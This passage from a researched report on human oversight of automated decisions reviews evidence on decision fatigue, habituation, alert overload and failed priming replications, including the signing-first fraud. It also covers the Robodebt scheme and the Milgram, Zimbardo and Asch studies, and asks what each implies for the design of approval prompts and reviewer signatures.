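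The study is less precise than readers might expect from its total of 231,076 calls, because the overlap test of urgency used only 9,648 calls and the break test 3,794. Those samples were still large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.2, half the size of the effect that members of the same team had earlier reported for surgeons.

The Scottish and Swedish results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Allan and colleagues found no significant link between referrals and the time or number of calls since the start of the shift, so neither study supports the idea that decisions drift as the working day goes on. The studies disagree about breaks, where the Swedish test is weaker. The Swedish researchers had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, some of which may have been paperwork. A nurse who takes 21 calls in a shift with two or three breaks also takes only about six calls between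 breaks, so a call just before a break follows only a few more calls without a break than a call just after it. A small effect of breaks remains possible, but the Swedish study, a registered report, is less open to selective analysis and found no sign of one.

Andersson and colleagues also show that their data could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. By the standards of many earlier studies, that rise would count as decision fatigue. Andersson and colleagues think it more likely that different people call at night, when other clinics are closed.

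Such problems make the rest of the literature hard to combine. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. About 45% of the tests of decision fatigue gave significant support. That is far more than the 5% or so expected by chance, so something often changes over a shift, but it may be the patients or the schedule rather than fatigue. Researchers also defined decision fatigue inconsistently, which gave them more ways to find it. Allan was one of the four reviewers, so the mixed verdict can't be explained by reviewers having a low opinion of the idea.

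Evidence from outside medicine has similar weaknesses. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate as they issued more in a day. But analysts can choose the order of their forecasts, so accuracy could also fall because they leave the companies they know least until last.

Decision fatigue is unproven as a general effect, and probably small where it exists. People do get tired, and someone who has been awake all night should not be approving changes to a hospital's database. But the evidence doesn't support the more specific claim that a few hours of ordinary decisions make people careless.

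### Habit, overload and reasonable shortcuts

Habituation is a better-supported explanation for careless clicking than decision fatigue. People respond less to a stimulus each time it recurs without consequence, as when someone who moves next to a railway stops noticing the trains. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, which is too soon for fatigue to be the cause.

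Anthony Vance, Anderson and others later followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Tiredness doesn't explain why changing the appearance would help.

Hospitals have a related problem called alert fatigue. Software warns doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests so often that they override most of the warnings. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested possible explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their workload made no difference, although the name "alert fatigue" suggests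 exhaustion.

These results favour overload, meaning too many alerts at once with too little information. They also count against a simple version of habituation, because clinicians did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite this study for the idea that acceptance rates "shift with fatigue", but it supports cutting repeated alerts more than it supports resting clinicians.

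People may also skip prompts because reading them isn't worth the time. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a command properly and one command in a thousand is harmful. A programmer who reads every command and catches every harmful one will spend 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, per catch. She is right to click through if the harm is a lost file she can restore in five minutes, but badly wrong if it is the deletion of a customer database, and the prompt may look much the same in both cases. Her employer may also disagree about whether reading is worth the time, since she saves the time and the customers bear the loss.

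In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been doing well. One recalled watching the system until it had proved reliable and then leaving it to work.

The team then gave 36 people six programming tasks each to do with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, although growing fatigue should have lowered the rate. But they had seen their results halfway through and had more practice by the second half, which could have hidden some effect of fatigue.

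People's most recent experience with the agent may have mattered more. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. A single success may have been enough to make people less careful, but these are small numbers from an analysis of task order, and having seen a visible failure at any earlier point made no overall difference.

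Claude Code's users also seem selective. According to Anthropic, they refuse about 3% of requests to run a command or change a file, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Plans may need correction more often, and they tend to come early, so the comparison is imperfect evidence of selectivity. Still, the same kinds of users readily object when a prompt contains information they care about.

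Any of these explanations, including fatigue, could account for the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. But decision fatigue should be worst after hard decisions, and the Swedish nurses made about 26 such decisions with no measurable drift. Anthropic's testers got worse over prompts that mostly required no thought. The two groups differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the contrast fits habit or sensible inattention better than fatigue.

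### Rest breaks or fewer prompts

The choice of explanation matters because each one leads to a different remedy:

| Why people approve carelessly | When they should improve | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | After a rest | Breaks and shorter shifts |
| Habituation | When prompts become rarer or look different | Fewer prompts, with a distinct design for dangerous actions |
| Overload | When fewer requests arrive together | Related steps grouped into one review, with repeats removed |
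| Reading isn't worth the time | When prompts are more often about real dangers | Prompts only for risky actions, with the consequences spelled out |

The case for giving approvers breaks depends on the fatigue explanation. Evidence that rest helps during continuous monitoring ("Watching a system that rarely fails") doesn't carry over well, because an approval prompt waits until someone answers it. A company may still want breaks for its staff's sake, but it has little reason to expect breaks to improve approvals.

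Fewer and more informative prompts have much broader support because they would help with the other three problems and might also reduce fatigue. They would be justified even if decision fatigue turned out not to exist. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several ways to achieve this, alongside breaks. An organisation can define which actions an agent may take alone, and the agent can finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. Reid and colleagues similarly propose that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, unusual or far-reaching.

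The error rates of Anthropic's classifier give a sense of the possible gain. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the classifier sends whatever it flags to a person:

- dangerous actions flagged: 83% of 100 = 83
- harmless actions flagged: 0.4% of 99,900 ≈ 400
- prompts that the person sees: about 483, of which one in six is about a real danger

Without the filter, the person would get 100,000 prompts, and one in a thousand would matter. The filter lets 17 dangerous actions go ahead without a prompt. A reviewer who read every prompt carefully would have caught many of those 17, but one who clicked through like Anthropic's testers would have missed 86 of the original 100. The filter also doesn't guarantee that the person will judge the 483 prompts well. Dangerous actions may also be far rarer than this in practice, which creates other difficulties (see "Planted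 errors in airport screening").

A changed design may work only while it is new, and a prompt that spells out the consequences takes longer to read. To learn what would help its own staff, a company could randomly assign some programmers to take regular breaks and others to see only filtered prompts, then compare how many dangerous commands and how many harmless ones each group refuses.

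## Priming, signatures and reminders to be honest

Adding a line to a screen takes far less engineering work than redesigning approval prompts, so an employer might ask reviewers to sign a statement that they have checked each case, or remind them of their duty before they decide. A signature that only records who approved a decision does not depend on any psychological finding. But an employer who expects the signature to make reviewers more careful, or expects a picture or colour to influence them without their noticing, is relying on research about small cues, much of which has replicated very badly.

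### Small cues in oversight designs

The EDPS briefing cites no study of priming or signatures in its 56 notes or its bibliography, so its remark about display colours is unsupported.

A bright green "accept" button beside a grey "reject" button could make an operator accept a decision too quickly, because it is easier to find and looks like the recommended choice. Some psychologists have also claimed that colours work as hidden cues. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) mentions studies in which seeing red lowered people's intellectual performance. Only this hidden influence would be social priming, in which incidental cues are said to change later behaviour without the person noticing.

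The EDPS also recommends "awareness checkpoints", such as short questions about a scenario, which make an operator look again at what the system is doing. These checkpoints don't depend on social priming either, because the operator has to notice and answer the questions.

We can't tell from one briefing how other designers of oversight reason. But governments did use research on signatures for tax and fee forms, and a company that copied those forms for its reviewers would be relying on the same evidence.

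### The walking-speed study

People recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen "nurse". Psychologists call this semantic priming. In social priming, a word is supposed to affect what people do as well.

The most famous example comes from experiments that John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows published in 1996. Students unscrambled sentences, and some were given sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". The researchers then secretly timed the students walking down the corridor, and those who had seen the old-age words were slower. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a critical history published in August 2026, gives the effects as d = 1.04 and d = 0.79, in two experiments with 30 students each. At d = 1.04, there is about a 77% chance that a randomly chosen student who had seen the words would be slower than one who hadn't.

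Doyen, Klein and colleagues repeated the study with 120 Belgian students in *Behavioral Priming* (2012), using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had seen the old-age words walked the distance in 6.27 seconds and the others in 6.39, so the words did not slow students down.

The team then tested whether the experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten experimenters, told half that the words would make people walk more slowly and the other half that the words would make people walk faster, and had them test 50 more students. The experimenters timed the students with stopwatches, while the hidden sensors still timed them too.

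| What the experimenters expected | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

Students walked slowly when experimenters expected them to, perhaps because the experimenters treated them differently. Experimenters who expected fast walking recorded a speed-up that the sensors did not detect. A company testing a reminder on its own staff could make either mistake if the manager who favours the reminder also briefs the reviewers and scores their work.

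Bargh replied that his experimenter had not known which words each student saw. He also suggested that Doyen and colleagues had used too many old-age words, and that their Belgian students might not associate age with slowness. But the team had surveyed 80 people to choose words that suited those students. According to Replication Index, the team later ran another study to meet Bargh's objections, and it also failed to replicate the effect.

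Replication Index also found earlier failures that nobody had reported as failures. In 1998, for example, two experiments produced nonsignificant effects of 0.25 and 0.29, but the researchers presented the paper as evidence for a different effect. A meta-analysis of the 15 tests available by 2012, corrected for publication bias, gives an average effect of d = 0.42, with an interval from just below zero to 0.71. If 0.42 were the true effect, an experiment with 30 students would reach significance about 20% of the time, and two such experiments would both reach it about 4% of the time.

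### Professors, hostility and 70 close replications

In another well-known study from 1998, students who had imagined life as a professor scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia test than those who had imagined being a soccer hooligan. Ap Dijksterhuis, one of the original researchers, helped to design a replication. The professor-priming *Registered replication report* (2018) combined results from 23 laboratories, with 4,493 students, and found a gap of 0.14 percentage points, less than a twentieth of a question on a 30-question test.

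A 1979 study is closer to a reviewer's work because it examined how people judge ambiguous information. Participants read about Donald, a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. Those who had first unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than the others did. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) found a difference of 0.08 points among 5,610 people in 22 laboratories. The difference was barely statistically significant and far too small to matter to someone reading a benefits claim. When participants rated a list of ambiguous acts instead of Donald, the difference was 0.08 points in the opposite direction.

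Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. Only 12 of the replications (17%) gave a significant result in the original direction. All 12 were among the 18 replications that involved at least one of the original researchers. The average effect across those 18 was d = 0.40. Independent teams ran the other 52, and none succeeded. Their average effect was d = 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

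If priming did nothing, chance alone would produce about one success in 52 attempts, so finding none is unsurprising. If the true effect were a modest d = 0.2, a replication with 130 participants would detect it about one time in five, and 52 such attempts should produce about ten successes.

The independent teams may have chosen findings they already doubted, so the 52 failures don't prove that every priming effect is false. Some psychologists would also argue that the original researchers succeed because they know how to run these delicate experiments. Mac Giolla and colleagues find this hard to believe, since more than 160 people worked on the independent replications. Even if it were true, an oversight designer couldn't rely on the effects, because a company can't have the original researchers present whenever a reviewer opens a file.

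### The case for priming

Dai and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion from 351 studies, with an average effect of d = 0.37. They consider the effect real because it survived most of their corrections for publication bias. The size of the corrected effect depends heavily on what one assumes about which studies journals publish:

| Evidence | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 |
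| Unpublished studies only | 0.26 |
| Corrected for severe bias towards significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Corrected for severe bias towards significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

A strong preference for results in the predicted direction seems more realistic, since a team that hopes to show that old-age words slow people down has less reason to publish the opposite. Dai and colleagues point out that the preregistered figure is based on only 13 effects. Its interval, from −0.20 to 0.24, is wide enough to include a small effect. They also argue that replicators, too, can choose how they run a study and that journals may find failures more newsworthy. These are fair objections to relying on 13 effects, but the 52 independent replications give a much more precise estimate that is also close to zero.

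Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023) offer a broader defence in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*. They reviewed 36 multi-laboratory replications and counted 27 as complete failures. They suggest that these replications failed partly because participants were not engaged. The replication teams often had to discard 20% to 40% of their data, for instance because participants failed attention checks, and in several projects the procedure did not produce the intended state of mind. A researcher with a new theory has a strong incentive to hold participants' attention, but one of 30 teams in a replication may just want to finish.

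Baumeister and colleagues' argument has some force for experiments that try to make people sad or afraid. It is weaker for priming, which is supposed to work through cues that people barely notice, and they themselves call priming's record in these projects "dismal". A reviewer on her two-hundredth file is also more like a bored participant than an attentive one, so a cue that works only on fully engaged people will fail for the reviewers who need it most.

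### Signing at the top of the form

Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, proposed that people would fill in forms more honestly if they signed at the top. Most forms put the signature at the end, after the person has decided what to report. The researchers reasoned that people who signed first would have honesty in mind while they filled in the form.

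In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their own earnings from a puzzle task and claimed travel expenses. Those who signed first cheated less. The third study used 13,488 car insurance policies, whose holders had to report their mileage. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles (10%) more than those who signed at the bottom. The researchers took the higher figure to be more honest because people who drive more can expect to pay more for insurance.

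Governments acted on the finding. The Association for Psychological Science's *Signature Honesty* describes a US government form on which vendors report their own sales, which determine the fee they owe. A federal team of behavioural scientists added a signature prompt to the start of the form. Median reported sales rose, but the old form had no signature prompt, so the test could not show whether the position of a signature matters. A British local authority did compare signatures at the top and bottom of a tax form and found no significant difference.

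Those details of the government trials come from Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. Three of the team had tried to extend the 2012 finding to online forms but repeatedly found no effect. They then invited the original researchers to join them in a direct replication of the first laboratory experiment, with 1,235 participants instead of 101. Signing first made no significant difference to how many people cheated, how much they cheated or what expenses they claimed. Over half of the comparison group cheated, so there was enough dishonesty for a reduction to show. None of the six new studies, which had 5,794 participants in total, found the effect.

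The team also re-examined the insurance data and noticed that the two groups had differed before the experiment began. Customers who would sign at the bottom averaged 75,035 miles on the odometer, and those who would sign at the top averaged 59,693. That gap is more than six times the effect the 2012 paper reported. Kristal and colleagues thought the random assignment might have failed, and they posted the data online.

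Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found much worse problems, which the research blog Data Colada published in August 2021:

- Real drivers cluster around typical distances, but in the file the miles driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000. For the first car on each policy, 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and nobody had driven more.
- Customers' earlier odometer readings included many round numbers, as one would expect when people write down a mileage by hand. In the later readings, round numbers were no more common than others.
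- Half of the earlier readings for the first car were in one font and half in another. Customers in one font had near-twins in the other, whose readings were higher by less than 1,000 miles.

Data Colada concluded that someone had duplicated customer records and created the later readings with a random number generator, though the data could not show who did it. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, a date given by Mazar (2023), a co-author. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later also raised concerns about the first laboratory experiment.

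Even without the fabrication, the case for moving the signature would have been weak, because the replications had already failed. But those replications mostly compared signing first with signing last, and Kristal and colleagues say they make no claim about whether signatures, oaths or honour codes work in general. Only their first study compared signing first with not signing, and people reported about the same dice rolls either way.

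### The Ten Commandments and watching eyes

A reminder of duty could be a moral text, and a well-known experiment seemed to support using one. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, then gave them a chance to exaggerate how many puzzles they had solved. Those who had recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a preregistered replication whose main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. This time, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 0.11 more puzzles, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

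The evidence on pictures of eyes is more mixed. In 2006 Melissa Bateson and colleagues put a picture of either eyes or flowers above an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes as in the weeks with flowers. Two meta-analyses that Stefanie Northover and colleagues published in 2017 found that such images do not make people more generous. A 2019 meta-analysis by Keith Dear and colleagues found that they reduced antisocial behaviour, such as littering, by about a third across 15 experiments. The images may affect generosity and rule-breaking differently, or publication bias may have inflated the 2019 estimate.

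Neither result gives an employer much reason to put a picture of eyes on a reviewer's screen. A reviewer who skims a file is usually trying to save time, and she knows that a picture can't see her. If a supervisor rechecks a sample of her cases, she has reason to expect that someone will notice the skimming.

A reminder about the reviewer's task might work better than a reminder of the Ten Commandments, but there is also little evidence for that. Stressing people's responsibility had no significant effect in the experiment on choosing job candidates ("Automation bias and Article 14 of the EU AI Act").

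### Honesty oaths

Explicit promises have a better record than hidden cues. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could keep more money by underreporting their income for tax. People either took an oath before reporting their income or took none. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, while the other 11 had no clear effect. The most effective oath nearly halved evasion.

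This does not contradict the signature replications, because Zickfeld and colleagues compared an oath with no oath, whereas Kristal and colleagues mainly compared two places for the same signature. People also read the oath and know what they are agreeing to, so it doesn't rely on hidden influence. But the wording mattered, and neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best. An employer who writes an oath without testing it therefore has roughly even odds of ending up with one that doesn't work.

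The result also may not apply to reviewers. The players knew their true income and were tempted to lie about it for money. A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation often believes it is right, so promising to be honest will not help her see the mistake. An oath is more likely to deter reviewers from signing for cases they haven't read.

Suppose a reviewer signs for 1,000 cases but skips reading 200 of them, and that an oath as effective as the best one in the experiment cuts this to 100. If one case in 100 contains an error and she catches 80% of the errors in the cases she reads, the oath leads to this many more catches:

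- 100 extra cases read × 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.8

That is less than one extra error per 1,000 cases. An oath takes seconds, so it may still be worth having, but only if people don't start clicking through it like any other prompt. Zickfeld and colleagues used a single game, so their results don't show whether an oath still works on the thousandth case.

### Telling people what an AI is like

Some research on AI uses "priming" to mean something different. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Everyone then talked to the same chatbot. Those told it was caring rated it as more trustworthy and effective.

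The researchers called this priming people's beliefs, but the participants knew what they had been told and had reason to take it into account. The walking-speed study's failure to replicate is therefore not evidence against the chatbot study, or against notices that an AI system makes mistakes. Such notices have their own mixed record, and designers should judge them by that. A designer who confuses the two kinds of "priming" could also make the opposite mistake and cite the chatbot study as support for a coloured border or a picture of eyes.

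### What a reviewer's signature is for

Cigna's medical directors had to sign denials, but they did so without reading patient records, according to former Cigna doctors. The signatures still connected each denial to a doctor who was supposed to have made the decision, which gave patients something specific to challenge in court.

A signature can therefore help to assign responsibility even if it has no effect on the reviewer's honesty or attention. It records who approved a decision and what that person claimed to have done. This works equally well at the top or bottom of a form, so an organisation that moved its signature box because of the 2012 paper doesn't need to move it back.

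The statement's wording matters more for this purpose than its position. "I have reviewed this case" is hard to disprove, because almost any glance could count as a review. An auditor can compare "I opened the medical record and read the doctor's notes" with the computer's log. If the record was never opened, the auditor knows the statement is false without having to judge how carefully anyone was thinking.

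Holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if she could have done what she signed for. The EDPS warns organisations against using the people who supervise automated systems as scapegoats, and a signature makes scapegoating them easier. If a manager allows ten seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read, the reviewer's name on the form will hide the manager's part in the decision. An organisation that requires signed statements should also record how much time and information each reviewer had, and who set those limits.

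## Whether an overseer can refuse

A reviewer who notices an error may still let it through because she can't stop it or expects trouble if she tries. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients based on a faulty calculation, although staff, lawyers and tribunal members had pointed out the fault. Psychologists often explain such behaviour with three studies of situational pressure, by Stanley Milgram, Philip Zimbardo and Solomon Asch, which have held up to very different degrees.

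### How Robodebt produced debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid them, compared the income people reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period. It then claimed a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

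Averaging annual income gives the wrong fortnightly figures for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual pay of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

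The department had reason to expect this. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those worked out by hand, according to a summary of the official inquiry released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the inquiry, a Royal Commission that reported in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview. By January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion.

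### Who could have stopped the notices

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and contacted recipients, and if necessary their employers, before raising a debt. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. The planned savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the first letters, and officers had instructions to direct people to the website.

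The department had promised the Cabinet 866,857 reviews and gross savings of A$1.1 billion. The branch that devised the scheme was already under pressure to carry out more reviews. Holmes concluded that the focus on savings and numbers had ruled out stopping.

Several people objected anyway. Holmes's report describes most of these objections, and InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) describes the one from the tax office.

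| Who objected | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy | 2014 | Human Services left averaging out of the proposal it sent to the Cabinet |
| Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | 2016 and 2017 | She told her supervisor, her director and finally the head of the department, who did not engage with her concerns |
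| A tax office director, who asked the department to "cease and desist" using the data | 2017 | Human Services insisted that the work continue |
| Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Several decisions | Human Services dealt with the individual cases and ignored the reasoning |
| An outside law firm | 2018 | Nobody finalised its draft advice or acted on it |

None of these people could stop the notices. A tribunal member could cancel one person's debt, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could publish a critical report. But Social Services officials gave him a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice, and in April 2017 he reported that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that Robodebt was legal. The government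 stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court.

Some of the officials who knew about the problem also concealed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people Holmes had referred to it. One intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that the other four, including Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a separate inquiry found 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell's breaches included creating a culture that prevented people from properly raising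 problems.

Taylor was probably not unusual. In a union survey described in The Canberra Times' *CPSU survey reveals what DHS staff really think about robo debt*, more than two-thirds of staff said they had concerns before the programme started. They answered after the scandal had broken, so hindsight may have raised the figure.

### The EDPS's account of the case

The EDPS gives a different account, based on a 2024 teaching case. It writes that human operators were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but that many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. On this account, the operators had the power and understanding to override the system but had the wrong intentions.

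The EDPS's account describes the online system poorly, because its designers wanted to reduce human involvement and preferably remove it. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The account fits the other phases better, since staff processed cases manually before the online system started, and from 2017 someone had to take a manual step before the system applied averaging. The EDPS dates the scheme from 2016, but the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* dates it from July 2015, when the manual programme began.

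Even in the manual phases, careful review would not have been enough, because averaging was the department's policy. An officer who checked a notice against her instructions could have found nothing wrong with it. The EDPS is right that pressure to process a high volume of cases discouraged scrutiny. But its remedy for unfitting intentions, which includes clear roles and ethical training, might only have produced more employees whom the department would ignore, as it ignored Taylor.

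### Milgram's shock experiments

Milgram ran his experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s. In the best-known version, 40 men believed they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told them to shock another man for every wrong answer, raising the voltage from 15 to 450 in 30 steps. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter had four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the highest voltage.

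With so few people, the true rate for that situation could plausibly be between about 50% and 78%. Ethical rules now prevent a full replication, so in 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the procedure only up to 150 volts, the point at which the actor first demands to be let out. In his study, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in the version he copied. In that version, 26 of the 33 who passed 150 volts went on to 450 volts. If the same share of Burger's participants had done so, about 55% would have reached 450 volts. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues ran a similar test in Poland, published in 2017, with only the first ten switches, and 72 of 80 people pressed the tenth.

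The partial replications support Milgram's basic observation that many people will go further than they want to when an experimenter tells them to continue, but the recordings and papers in Yale's archive raise doubts about what his full result means. Gina Perry found that the experimenter often pressed reluctant participants well beyond the four scripted prompts. When Milgram later sent participants a questionnaire, 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and another 24% said they had believed it despite some doubts. In 2020 Perry and colleagues reported that participants who had believed the shocks were real were more likely to have refused to continue. Milgram's 65% may therefore overstate how many people would knowingly give a stranger the maximum shock, though participants who had obeyed had a reason to say afterwards that they had not believed the shocks were real.

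Psychologists also disagree about why people continued. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people identified with the experimenter's scientific cause and thought their contribution was worthwhile. Burger's recordings are consistent with this, since nobody continued after hearing the last prompt, the only one that is plainly an order. However, anyone who heard it had already resisted three others. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney therefore tested the prompts separately in a milder task that asked people to apply unpleasant adjectives to increasingly pleasant groups. Appeals to the needs of the experiment worked better than the order. But Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz found that Milgram's obedient participants, when interviewed straight after the session, more often explained that they had not thought the other man was really being harmed.

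An employer can help reviewers who comply out of fear of their manager by protecting them from retaliation, but protection will do little for reviewers who comply because they believe in the employer's cause, since they don't want to refuse. Ministers presented Robodebt as a defence of taxpayers against people who cheated the welfare system, and some officials may have believed it. Nobody has tested whether this belief explains the officials' behaviour better than fear for their careers does.

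### The Stanford prison study

In 1971 Zimbardo built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners. He planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped after six days, by which time some guards were humiliating the prisoners. He presented it as evidence that a role and a setting can make ordinary people cruel.

Thibault Le Texier examined the study's archive and interviewed participants for a 2019 paper. He found that Zimbardo's team had told the guards what kind of atmosphere to create and supplied many of the rules and routines. A student acting as warden, who had earlier run his own mock prison, urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards thought they were helping to run the experiment and did not know that the researchers were studying them too.

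Zimbardo replied that his team had banned physical violence and had given no detailed instructions on how to be a guard. He thought the pressure on the reluctant guard was mild compared with what happens in real prisons. Even if he was right, the study can't show that the role alone made the guards cruel, because every guard was also coached. When Haslam and Reicher set up another mock prison for a BBC programme and did not coach the guards, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

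Oversight designers should not rely on the Stanford prison experiment. At most, it illustrates that people may behave badly when the people in charge encourage them to, and Australia's Robodebt scheme is better evidence for that.

### Asch's line experiments

In the 1950s, Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone made errors less than 1% of the time. But when a group of actors gave the same wrong answer first, participants gave it too in about 37% of cases.

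Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants and published the results in 2023. People gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, close to Asch's figure. Paying for correct answers reduced this to 25%. In another part of the study, 38% of answers to political questions went along with the group.

This finding has replicated well, but it applies to fewer oversight designs than its fame suggests. Participants heard several people give the same answer, then had to answer aloud in front of them. A committee that reviews AI decisions by going round the table puts its members in a similar position, and can avoid this by collecting written votes first. A benefits officer working alone at a computer faces a different pressure ("Automation bias and Article 14 of the EU AI Act"), as does an officer who knows that a colleague will check the same file ("A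 second reviewer and the four-eyes principle").

### Fair and unfair recommendations

The EDPS briefing's bibliography lists nothing by Milgram, Zimbardo or Asch. The briefing's warnings about overseers who won't refuse are based on cases such as Robodebt and on an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Sterz and colleagues, who supplied the idea of "fitting intentions", base their argument mainly on job design and conflicts between roles.

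In 2025, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system and others without. One system was designed to reduce bias, and another lacked that protection. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

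If reviewers follow both systems equally, the fairness of the result depends heavily on which system the employer buys. The experiment is closer to real oversight than Milgram's laboratory was, since it used professionals and familiar kinds of decisions. But the reviewers may have followed both systems equally either because they didn't care about bias or because they didn't see it. Someone who looks at one application at a time can't easily tell that a system rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Statistics on many decisions would help reviewers who didn't see the bias, but not reviewers who didn't care about it.

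The finding about company interests suggests that motivation was at least part of the problem. Sterz and colleagues describe how this can happen without bad intent. A personnel manager has to invite the best candidates and also check that the AI is fair. If she can correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she can't fully do both.

### What it costs a reviewer to refuse

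Reviewers may rarely refuse even when they are neither obedient nor indifferent. When Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, advisers had formal authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring reviewers to explain each override can also discourage refusal, because a reviewer who doubts her explanation will be tempted to accept the output.

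A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a reviewer believes that an output is wrong with probability p. Overriding it costs her c hours of paperwork, plus b hours of trouble if she turns out to be mistaken. Accepting a wrong output costs her s hours on average, which is small if errors are seldom traced to her. If she considers only her own trouble, she will override when:

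- p × s > c + (1 − p) × b, which means p > (c + b) / (s + b)

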